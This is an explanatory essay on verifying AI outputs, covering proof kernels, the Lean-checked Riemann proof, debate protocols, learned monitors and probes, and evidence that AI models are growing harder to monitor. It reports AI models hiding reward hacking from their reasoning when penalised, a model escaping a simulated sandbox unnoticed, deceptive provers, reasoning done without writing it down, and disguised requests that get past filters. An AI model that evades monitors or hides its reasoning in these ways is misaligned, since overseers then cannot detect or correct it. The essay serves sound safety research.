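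When the checker reaches the expression *f a*, it works out the types of *f* and *a* and tests whether *a* proves the statement that *f* requires. If so, it accepts *f a* as a proof of *Q*. If *a* proves anything else, even a similar statement, it rejects the proof. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) sets out the core of the logic in 13 rules of this kind, and Lean adds further mechanisms for defining new types of object. None of the rules depends on how *f* and *a* were found, so they apply equally to a mathematician's proof and to one that an AI system found by trying a million candidates.

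Lean's kernel is the part that applies the rules. People and AI systems write proofs in a more convenient language, and a large body of other software expands them into the full expressions that the kernel reads. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which applies Lean to patent law, treats all of that software as untrusted. The paper puts the software and its mathematical library at millions of lines, any of which could contain a bug that produces a wrong proof, and relies on the kernel to catch the error.

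The kernel's size depends on where one draws its boundary. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* gives about 5,000 lines of code. In *Trusted codebase size*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn answered a question from Dvořák (2025) with a rough guess of 20,000 lines for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for independent checkers. A few experts could read even 20,000 lines, though that is much longer than the test for a sorted list.

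### Seventeen million lines

One striking use of a proof checker concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no human-readable paper, and that Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

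No referee could have read that, but the proof was certified within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file.

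Andrew Sutherland of MIT published run times for several of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set and reported it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Between them and the community statement, at least five checkers accepted the proof:

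| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Part of Lean, written in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent program, written in Rust | Accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, modelled on the official kernel | Accepted all modules, five of them only after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof that it is sound | Accepted the full proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
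| con-ron | Version of con-leche in Rust | Accepted the proof |

An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it did not support one kind of definition that the proof used. Sutherland noted that this was not a rejection, and the newer version handled the definition. A checker should decline whatever it cannot process, because its limitations then cause false alarms rather than missed errors.

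Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The shorter proof is easier to study, but the original was just as valid.

Mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Programs of a few thousand lines had established that an AI system's work was correct before any person understood it. Those programs could not have found the proof, so a checker can be far less capable than its master and still catch all the master's mistakes, if the master supplies the right kind of evidence.

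### What people still have to trust

A kernel establishes that a proof proves a formal statement. Whether the statement means what people think it means is something they have to judge for themselves. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because Mathlib's statement is short. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. In ordinary notation, it reads as follows for every complex number *s*:

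$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this work more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored the definitions to it. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to Mathlib's.

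Such a statement is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. It says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, which is false in Lean because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this error when nobody could prove the theorem. An error that made a statement too weak would be more dangerous, because a master might prove the weak version and the kernel would rightly accept the proof.

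Longer statements are harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library, and the Xena post doesn't mention anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The post's strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence, because a badly garbled version would probably be false, but it is much weaker than the kernel's guarantee.

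People may also assume that a certificate proves more than it does. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count about 38 of the files, or one in eight, do not state the main theorem of the paper they belong to. OpenAI never claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean could have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked those theorems.

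The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof was invalid and passed because of two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The nanoda bug had already been fixed in the current version, and Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of the report.

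In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argued that putting less into the kernel is better than adding independent checkers. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through, and compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. The bug was in the Lean kernel's built-in support for elaborate definitions. Some other systems derive the same features outside the kernel from a few basic axioms.

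But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. These mistakes show that a second checker can help, although they were bugs people had gone looking for, not false theorems someone had published. This doesn't refute Paulson's argument for smaller kernels, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) also mentions work on simpler kernels for Lean.

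Lean's developers also set out to prove that a checker could not accept a false theorem. Con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, comes with such a proof. The official kernel checked the proof, and that kernel has had bugs. But for con-leche's logic to be unsound, the proof would have to contain an error that happened to slip through one of those bugs. The proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. De Moura thinks any remaining problem is most likely to be in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so con-ron runs the same algorithm through a different compiler.

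Some certificates require people to trust more than this. *count-catcher* (2026) describes a tool that turns certificates about the number of solutions to a logical formula into Lean theorems. Users don't have to trust the certificate file, but the tool runs part of the check as ordinary compiled code to save time, so they also have to trust Lean's compiler and arithmetic library.

This effort is a response to AI. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that very few serious kernel bugs were discovered for many years, until AI models became good at finding them. Some people then worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen one do this unless somebody asked it to. The precaution is still sensible, since a master that searches millions of possible proofs would be very good at finding any bug in the checker.

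### Certificates for other kinds of answer

The method extends most easily to software, where people can also state some properties exactly. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites programs to make them smaller and supplies a certificate for each change. Half of the accepted checks took 2 milliseconds or less, and the slowest took 1.3 seconds. People have to trust a 9,921-line checker, a set of supporting proofs, and two assumptions about how the rewritten programs will run. Certificates have limits because no method can decide every property of every program, but a master only needs to prove the properties of the programs it delivers.

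*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes checkable outputs among the ways to gain confidence in both specialised and general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of critical computer systems, want to surround opaque AI systems with simpler components. An answer that comes with a machine-checkable justification would suit this approach, because conventional software could check the justification.

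A language model that decides whether a person qualifies for a pension could return the rule it applied, the facts it relied on and each step of its reasoning. If the rule requires an age of at least 67 and ten years of residence, a short program could confirm that the rule is in the official list, look up the date of birth in a public register and do the arithmetic. The program would catch the error if the model had misapplied the rule. But if the applicant spent two of those ten years mostly abroad, somebody has to decide whether those two years count as residence, which logic alone can't determine. The program can only confirm that the conclusion follows if they do count.

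The same difficulty arises in patent law, the subject of *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*. Lean can verify that a conclusion about infringement follows from a list of matches between a patent and a product, but it has to take the matches as given. Deciding whether a particular hinge counts as the "flexible joint" in a patent, for example, requires reading and judgement.

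A certificate therefore moves the uncertainty from the reasoning to the premises. This is useful when the reasoning is long and the premises are few, as in a tax calculation or a proof. It is much less useful when nearly all the difficulty is in the premises, as when a doctor is deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of the idea would require a certificate for an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a framework with three parts:

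- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The certificate may be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will. In symbols, with *M* for the world model, *S* for the specification and ε for the risk that society is willing to accept, the second kind of guarantee is

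$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}(\text{the system's effects violate } S) \le \varepsilon$$

The trolley that brakes before it hits a wall is a simple example. Its world model is the equation for stopping distance, its specification is that it must not touch the wall, and its certificate is the short proof that it always stays in a recoverable state. The subscript *M* in the formula matters because a valid proof guarantees nothing if the world model is wrong, as with the trolley on wet rails.

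Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade once they understood the theory better. The comparison is fair but limited, because bridge builders had equations for loads and materials, and there are none for what happens when millions of people act on a chatbot's advice.

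The framework would require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "harm" is hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or learning them from data. A learned specification might be better than none, but it would bring back some of the opacity the certificate was supposed to remove, because people would have to trust a model of what they want.

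Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative. They think guaranteeing an AI system's behaviour in advance requires an understanding of its context, requirements and operation that people do not have. They would rather assume that AI components will fail and use guards to contain the failures. But guards need clear safety requirements too, as they point out, so their approach also faces the problem of specification.

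The proof part of the proposal looks less speculative now than it did in 2024. Proving anything about a large system requires very long formal proofs, which used to take enormous human effort. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work for 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. If a good world model and specification existed, AI systems might well be able to supply the proof. Producing the world model and specification has not become easier at anything like this rate, and the trouble with the definitions of finite simple groups suggests that it won't. A world model would need far more definitions than any theorem, and there would be no settled mathematics to compare them with.

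### Two debaters and a judge

When the quality of an answer depends on human judgement, such as whether a contract protects a client, there is no written specification to check it against. People could judge the contract by examining every clause, but that would take too long, so some researchers want a second AI system to point people to the clause that matters.

The idea draws on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier queries a powerful but untrusted prover, much as Blum and Kannan's checker queries a program. These methods can verify very hard computations, but only for tasks with precise mathematical definitions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) notes that the main theorems fail when the task depends on human judgements that the verifier can only request one at a time. The paper recovers an efficient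 check by having two provers compete.

Suppose one AI system defends a contract with an argument of 5,000 steps, each of which a person could judge. A second system looks for a mistake and points to step 3,141. The human judge reads that step and any earlier steps it relies on. The defender loses if the step is wrong, and the challenger loses if it is sound. The judge doesn't need to read the other steps, because an honest challenger would have pointed to any that were wrong.

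Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a protocol like this works under suitable assumptions. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest side needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large *T* becomes. For a million steps, log₂ *T* is about 20, so the honest side might do roughly 20 times the original work, give or take a constant factor. The result holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. An earlier version of debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, could require exponentially more work from the honest side, which might have made telling the truth impractical.

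The researchers also checked one of their main theorems in Lean, so it is as secure as the mathematics above, but how well it applies to real debates depends on its assumptions. The debaters must be able to lay out their reasoning in steps that people could judge correctly given enough time, and they must predict those judgements accurately. An expert's hunch about a negotiating partner may not break down into such steps. The theorem also uses human judgement as the standard of correctness, so a prejudice that all the judges share would count as truth.

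A dishonest debater may also build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, for example by dividing a false claim into a hundred plausible parts, at least one of which must be wrong. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers changed the rules so that the opponent assigns probabilities to the parts instead of naming the false one. They proved that an honest debater can then succeed with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in those probabilities do not change the conclusion. This is progress on a serious objection, but it is unclear how many real arguments are stable.

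### Training a model to be checkable

A language model can also learn to write answers that weaker judges find easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

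The researchers then trained a strong model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In some rounds the prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in others it had to write wrong solutions that would fool it, while the verifier learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People, who had taken no part in the training, became more accurate at judging the honest solutions but less accurate at judging the deceptive ones, so the training also made the prover better at misleading people.

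A prover trained this way to give checkable answers also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right. Recent work in mathematics suggests that we could avoid this loss by finding an answer first and making it checkable in a separate step. Hales describes AI systems that translate finished proofs written for people into Lean. The system that finds the proof can then use any method, because only the translation has to pass the kernel's check.

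Prover-verifier training also has a weakness that Lean avoids. Lean's kernel will reject a false proof however persuasive it is, and people can read the kernel to see why. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier was a neural network that had learned, from problems with known answers, what correct solutions tend to look like. If a prover finds a convincing kind of error that those problems didn't cover, the verifier may accept it, and nobody can rule this out by reading the network.

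## The case for checkers that are themselves learned models

Kirchner and colleagues trained a learned checker, meaning a verifier that is itself a model. Nobody can understand a learned checker by reading it, but its supporters accept this mainly because it doesn't need a written specification. No one can write an exact test for sound medical advice, but doctors can mark ten thousand answers as sound or unsound, and a model trained on their verdicts can then screen a million more.

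Developers can't prove that a learned checker works, so they measure how often it errs. Doctors similarly rely on some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. But a drug stays the same, while AI developers keep retraining and replacing the systems that a checker has to monitor.

### A compressed copy that checks the original

In *DeepDyve* (2020), Li, Li and colleagues adapted Austin's processor checker to neural networks that classify images. The master is a large network, and the checker is a much smaller one that receives the same image. If both give the same label, the system accepts it. If they differ, the master runs again, and the system accepts its second label.

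The design is meant for hardware faults, such as bits that radiation or an attacker has flipped in memory. Li and colleagues cite an attack that cut one network's accuracy from 68.9 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping 13 bits. Running the master again should give its normal answer, because the same temporary fault is very unlikely to strike twice. A false alarm only causes one extra run.

To build the checker, the researchers shrank every layer of the master to a fraction α of its width. They then trained the small network to match the probabilities that the master assigns to each label, as well as the correct labels. If *f*(α) is the share of images on which the two networks agree, the extra computation, as a fraction of one run of the master, is

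$$O(\alpha) = \alpha^2 + \bigl(1 - f(\alpha)\bigr)$$

The first term is the cost of the checker itself, since a network with layers a tenth as wide needs about a hundredth of the computation. The second term is the cost of the reruns. Agreement improved with size roughly as *f*(α) = *b* − *a*/α, where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each set of images. The total cost is then lowest at

$$\alpha = \sqrt[3]{a/2}$$

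For CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of ten kinds of object, *a* was 0.003. The best checker was therefore about 11 percent as wide as the master and needed about 1 percent of its computation. A smaller checker would have made the whole system slower, because it would have disagreed with the master more often.

This optimum depends on how much effort each disagreement takes to resolve. If that were a hundred times the effort of a rerun, perhaps because a person had to look at the image, the best checker under the same formula would be about half as wide as the master. A very small checker is a good choice mainly when false alarms take little effort to resolve.

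Li and colleagues tested the design on four sets of images by injecting random faults. In the last column, all wrong labels caused by a fault count as equally serious.

| Images | Agreement without faults | Extra computation | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 91.6% | 9.2% | 75.9% |
| 43 German traffic signs | 98.8% | 2.7% | 98.2% |
| 100 kinds of object | 75.8% | 27.5% | 74.3% |
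| 200 kinds of object | 79.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% |

A full duplicate would have needed 100 percent more computation in every row. The paper's summary figure is 90 percent of the risk removed for about 10 percent more computation, but the result was better than that for traffic signs and worse for the harder sets. With 100 kinds of object, the researchers reached that figure by protecting only the quarter of the classes that the master labelled most reliably. Deliberate attacks were easier to detect than random faults because they changed the network's internal values more, and the checker caught more than 97 percent of the errors from attacks on all four sets.

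The checker can also do a simpler version of the task. If it often confuses cats with dogs, the designer can merge the two into one class, "pet". The master then has to rerun less often, but the checker can no longer catch a fault that makes the master label a cat as a dog. Merging classes makes sense when confusing them is harmless, which is not true of "stop" and "yield" signs.

DeepDyve does not correct errors the master makes when working normally, and its checker is trained to repeat them. Suppose the master labels a particular cat as a dog. A checker that output "cat" would be right, but the only effect would be a rerun in which the master output "dog" again. Li and colleagues therefore wanted the checker to output "dog" too. If a flipped bit then changes the master's output to "truck", the two labels differ, and the rerun restores "dog".

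This makes sense when the aim is to restore the master's normal answer, right or wrong. But on the set with 100 kinds of object, the master mislabelled about one image in five even without a fault, and DeepDyve doesn't count these as failures. In terms of the lockstep example, the training is designed to push *c*, the probability that the checker repeats the master's error, towards 1 for mistakes that the master makes every time.

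### Checkers that look for wrong judgements

A checker for wrong judgements needs evidence that the master's answer is mistaken, and the master's own confidence is poor evidence. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues found that one image classifier gave its answer a probability above 80 percent in 63 percent of the cases it got wrong.

SelfChecker got better results by using the network's internal layers. It learns from the training images what each layer's values usually look like for each class. For a new image, it finds which class each layer's values most resemble, and it raises an alarm if most of a selected group of layers disagree with the final answer. In one example, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The values in its first layer looked most like those for a 1, but those in the second and third layers looked more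 like those for a 6.

Across four image datasets and three networks, SelfChecker caught 60.56 percent of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 2.04 percent of right ones, and the check took about 35 milliseconds. Its detection rate is well below DeepDyve's, but its problem is much harder because rerunning the network would repeat these errors. The method also relies on new images resembling the training images, so it may fail on unfamiliar images, where the master is also most likely to be wrong.

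A probe applies a similar idea to language models. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Engineers find the weights by training the probe on examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. If *h* has 10,000 entries, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 100 billion to produce one word. A person could print out all the probe's weights, but they would not know what the activations mean, so they would learn little from the weights about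 when the probe fails.

Other learned checkers read the master's output instead. An output classifier is trained on labelled examples to score a finished answer, and the system withholds any answer that scores above a threshold set by the developer. A language model acting as a judge receives the answer and written instructions, such as "reject any reply that recommends a dose without asking about allergies". The developer can change the rule just by rewriting the instructions, but the judge usually costs more to run than a classifier. For an agent that writes and runs code, a classifier can read each command before it runs and either allow it or ask the user. Deleting a folder may be harmless in one project and disastrous in another, so this classifier has to consider what the user asked for.

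Developers often combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own AI agents. The system starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

The upper layers of such a system don't have to be small. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Such a checker is about as complex as the master and just as opaque. It may still be useful, because finding a fault in a finished plan can be easier than making the plan, but it lacks the simplicity and transparency that made the small engineered checker attractive.

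How capable a judge must be probably depends on the faults it has to catch. A small model can recognise a command that deletes a folder, but it may well miss a subtle flaw in an encryption program. Some theorems also suggest that a checker with much less computation than its master must miss certain outputs. DeepDyve's formula for the best checker size doesn't help much here, because it describes how often a small network agrees with a large one, and a judge is useful only when it has sound reasons to disagree.

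### One bad output in 10,000

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if bad outputs are rare. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is bad, and that the checker catches 95 percent of bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of good ones. For a million outputs, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

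The checker raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real. That is 0.94 percent, or about one in 106. In general, if *r* is the share of outputs that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *q* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\,r}{d\,r + q\,(1-r)}$$

For half the alarms to be real, *q* would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.0095 percent, close to the rate of bad outputs. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would add only five real alarms.

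The same checker can therefore be very good for a master that is often wrong and nearly useless for one that rarely is. If SelfChecker monitored a classifier that was wrong 10 percent of the time, about 77 percent of its alarms would be correct. If the classifier were wrong on one image in 10,000, only about 0.3 percent would be.

Whether the false alarms matter depends on the fallback. If people spend five minutes on each of the 10,094 alarms, finding the 95 bad outputs will take about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for each. They may also stop paying attention, like the F-16 pilots who switched off their warning systems. If the fallback is to generate a new answer automatically, ten thousand false alarms per million outputs add only about 1 percent to the computing required.

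A cheaper way to reduce the number of alarms is to send them to a better checker. Suppose a stronger model reviews the 10,094 alarms and, like the first checker, detects 95 percent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. About 90 real and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are now real. The stronger model has read only 1 percent of the outputs, but the number of bad outputs that get through has risen from 5 to 10. In practice the stronger model would probably do worse, because good outputs that confused the first checker are likely to be confusing in general, and the two models may make the same errors.

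### Training the master against its checker

A developer who has a good checker may want to use it in training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If an alarm lowers the score, training will reduce the number of alarms, but there are two ways for that to happen:

$$\Pr(\text{bad output and alarm}) = \Pr(\text{bad output}) \times \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{bad output})$$

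The developer wants training to reduce the first factor on the right, but the score improves just as much if training reduces the second instead. In that case, the bad outputs continue and the checker stops catching them.

In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

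According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone judging progress by the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459.

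Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but its direction is as expected from the formula.

Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's account of its monitoring also has a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised keeps the checker informative, but it gives up a training signal that might have removed some of the bad behaviour.

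Keeping the checker out of the training score may not entirely remove the pressure to evade it. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it may be choosing the best-behaved version or the one whose faults the checker is worst at detecting. Choosing among ten versions exerts far less pressure than millions of training steps, but the pressure grows if the company repeats the process for every release.

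Another option is to keep training the checker too, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier. This requires a reliable source of correct answers for the checker to learn from. School mathematics has one, but for most of the work people want to give AI agents, somebody would have to judge the results.

### Masters that are becoming harder to monitor

A master can also become harder to check even if it was never trained against a checker. Many learned checkers depend on the master's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make this reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

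OpenAI found that models better at predicting text after their initial training, and models with certain architectural changes, were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is a more serious problem than Google's accident, because developers can prevent that accident by being careful about where a penalty applies, but they can't avoid making models better at predicting text, since that is largely their goal.

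The UK institute reported similar trends on 2 December 2026. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had predicted in the institute's report *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. In the follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

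*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A checker that reads only the written reasoning would have had nothing to examine. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

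Another experiment used a monitor that could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. The researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the least protected version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of them. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the public version may behave differently.

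The 45 percent depends on both how well the model escapes and how well the monitor detects escapes, so it is not a miss rate. It still suggests that a monitor that was adequate for last year's models may not be adequate for this year's. More encouragingly, the monitor in the same experiment caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Ordinary security measures therefore seem to help the learned checker as well as the sandbox, since a model that has to do more to escape gives the monitor more to detect.

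A checker that reads both actions and reasoning has more evidence, but innocent-looking reasoning can also lead it to miss behavior it should flag. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### What measurement can replace

A learned checker is as opaque as its master, so nobody can inspect it to find the inputs on which it fails. If it no longer learns and doesn't choose words randomly, it will also miss the same bad output every time, like the network in Pai's example. A bubble sort or a proof kernel can be wrong too, but people can find the mistake by reading the code and fix it permanently. Retraining a learned checker to catch one kind of error may make it worse at catching another.

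Measured performance can make up for some of this. If the master stays the same, the inputs resemble those in the test and mistakes are not too serious, most users need only a measured error rate. Spam filters have worked on this basis for decades. For a company that wants to catch most of its chatbot's bad answers, a classifier with a known detection rate is clearly better than no checker, and usually better than a short program that looks for forbidden words.

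False alarms are easy to measure, because good outputs are plentiful. Misses are much harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that a checker misses fewer than one bad output in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 bad outputs, all of which it catches, since

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If one output in 10,000 is bad, collecting 3,000 bad outputs means reviewing about 30 million, and someone has to recognise the bad ones without relying on the checker. Testers usually create bad outputs artificially instead, so the test result depends on how they create them.

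In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They kept the tasks and setting fixed and changed only how they generated the examples of harmful behaviour. The measured miss rate ranged from 0.5 percent to 23 percent. A company that had run only the easiest version of the test would have greatly overestimated how good its monitor was.

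The researchers developed all these examples using other monitors, so the higher miss rates did not come from tailoring the examples to the monitor under test. Keeping one checker out of training as a reserve is therefore less reassuring, because a master that has learned to get past the first checker may also get past the reserve. Artificial examples can also contain telltale signs that real misbehaviour would lack, and these affect the monitor's verdicts. Griffin and colleagues regard it as an open problem to show that any such test predicts how a monitor will perform in real use.

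Developers also have to know what to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more control over its written reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that people do not yet understand their limits well.

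The error rate of a learned checker is an average over the cases tested, whereas the error bound for Freivalds' test covers every possible wrong answer. That average is a reasonable guide as long as the master behaves the same in testing as in use, but the UK institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

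## The case that a general checker cannot be simpler than what it checks

Developers may be able to train learned checkers that make fewer errors, but several theorists argue that part of the problem is permanent. They have proved that some masters can get past any checker that uses much less computing than the master does, and that no checker can separate all safe programs from all unsafe ones. Most of the mathematics is standard. Its importance for AI depends on whether real masters resemble the ones in the proofs, and whether people can accept a checker that rejects some good outputs.

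### Requests that a fast filter cannot recognise

Companies that run chatbots often use a prompt filter to screen the user's request before the model receives it, and an output filter, which is a checker in the usual sense, to screen the answer. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether such filters can always work when nobody trusts the model.

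The conditions on the prompt filter are reasonable. Its developers may train it by sending requests to the model and studying the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings when in use. It must accept nearly all innocent requests and run much faster than the model. A filter as powerful as the model could do the model's work itself, and someone would then have to check that the filter was safe.

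Under these conditions, some models have no adequate prompt filter. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model and a source of disguised harmful requests such that every filter *F* much faster than the model satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[F\ \text{accepts an innocent request}] - \Pr[F\ \text{accepts a disguised one}]\bigr| \le \delta$$

Here δ is a small number that shrinks as the cryptographic keys get longer. If δ is 1 percent and the filter accepts 99 percent of innocent requests, it also accepts at least 98 percent of the disguised ones. A stricter filter would not help, because it would reject innocent requests at nearly the same rate as disguised ones.

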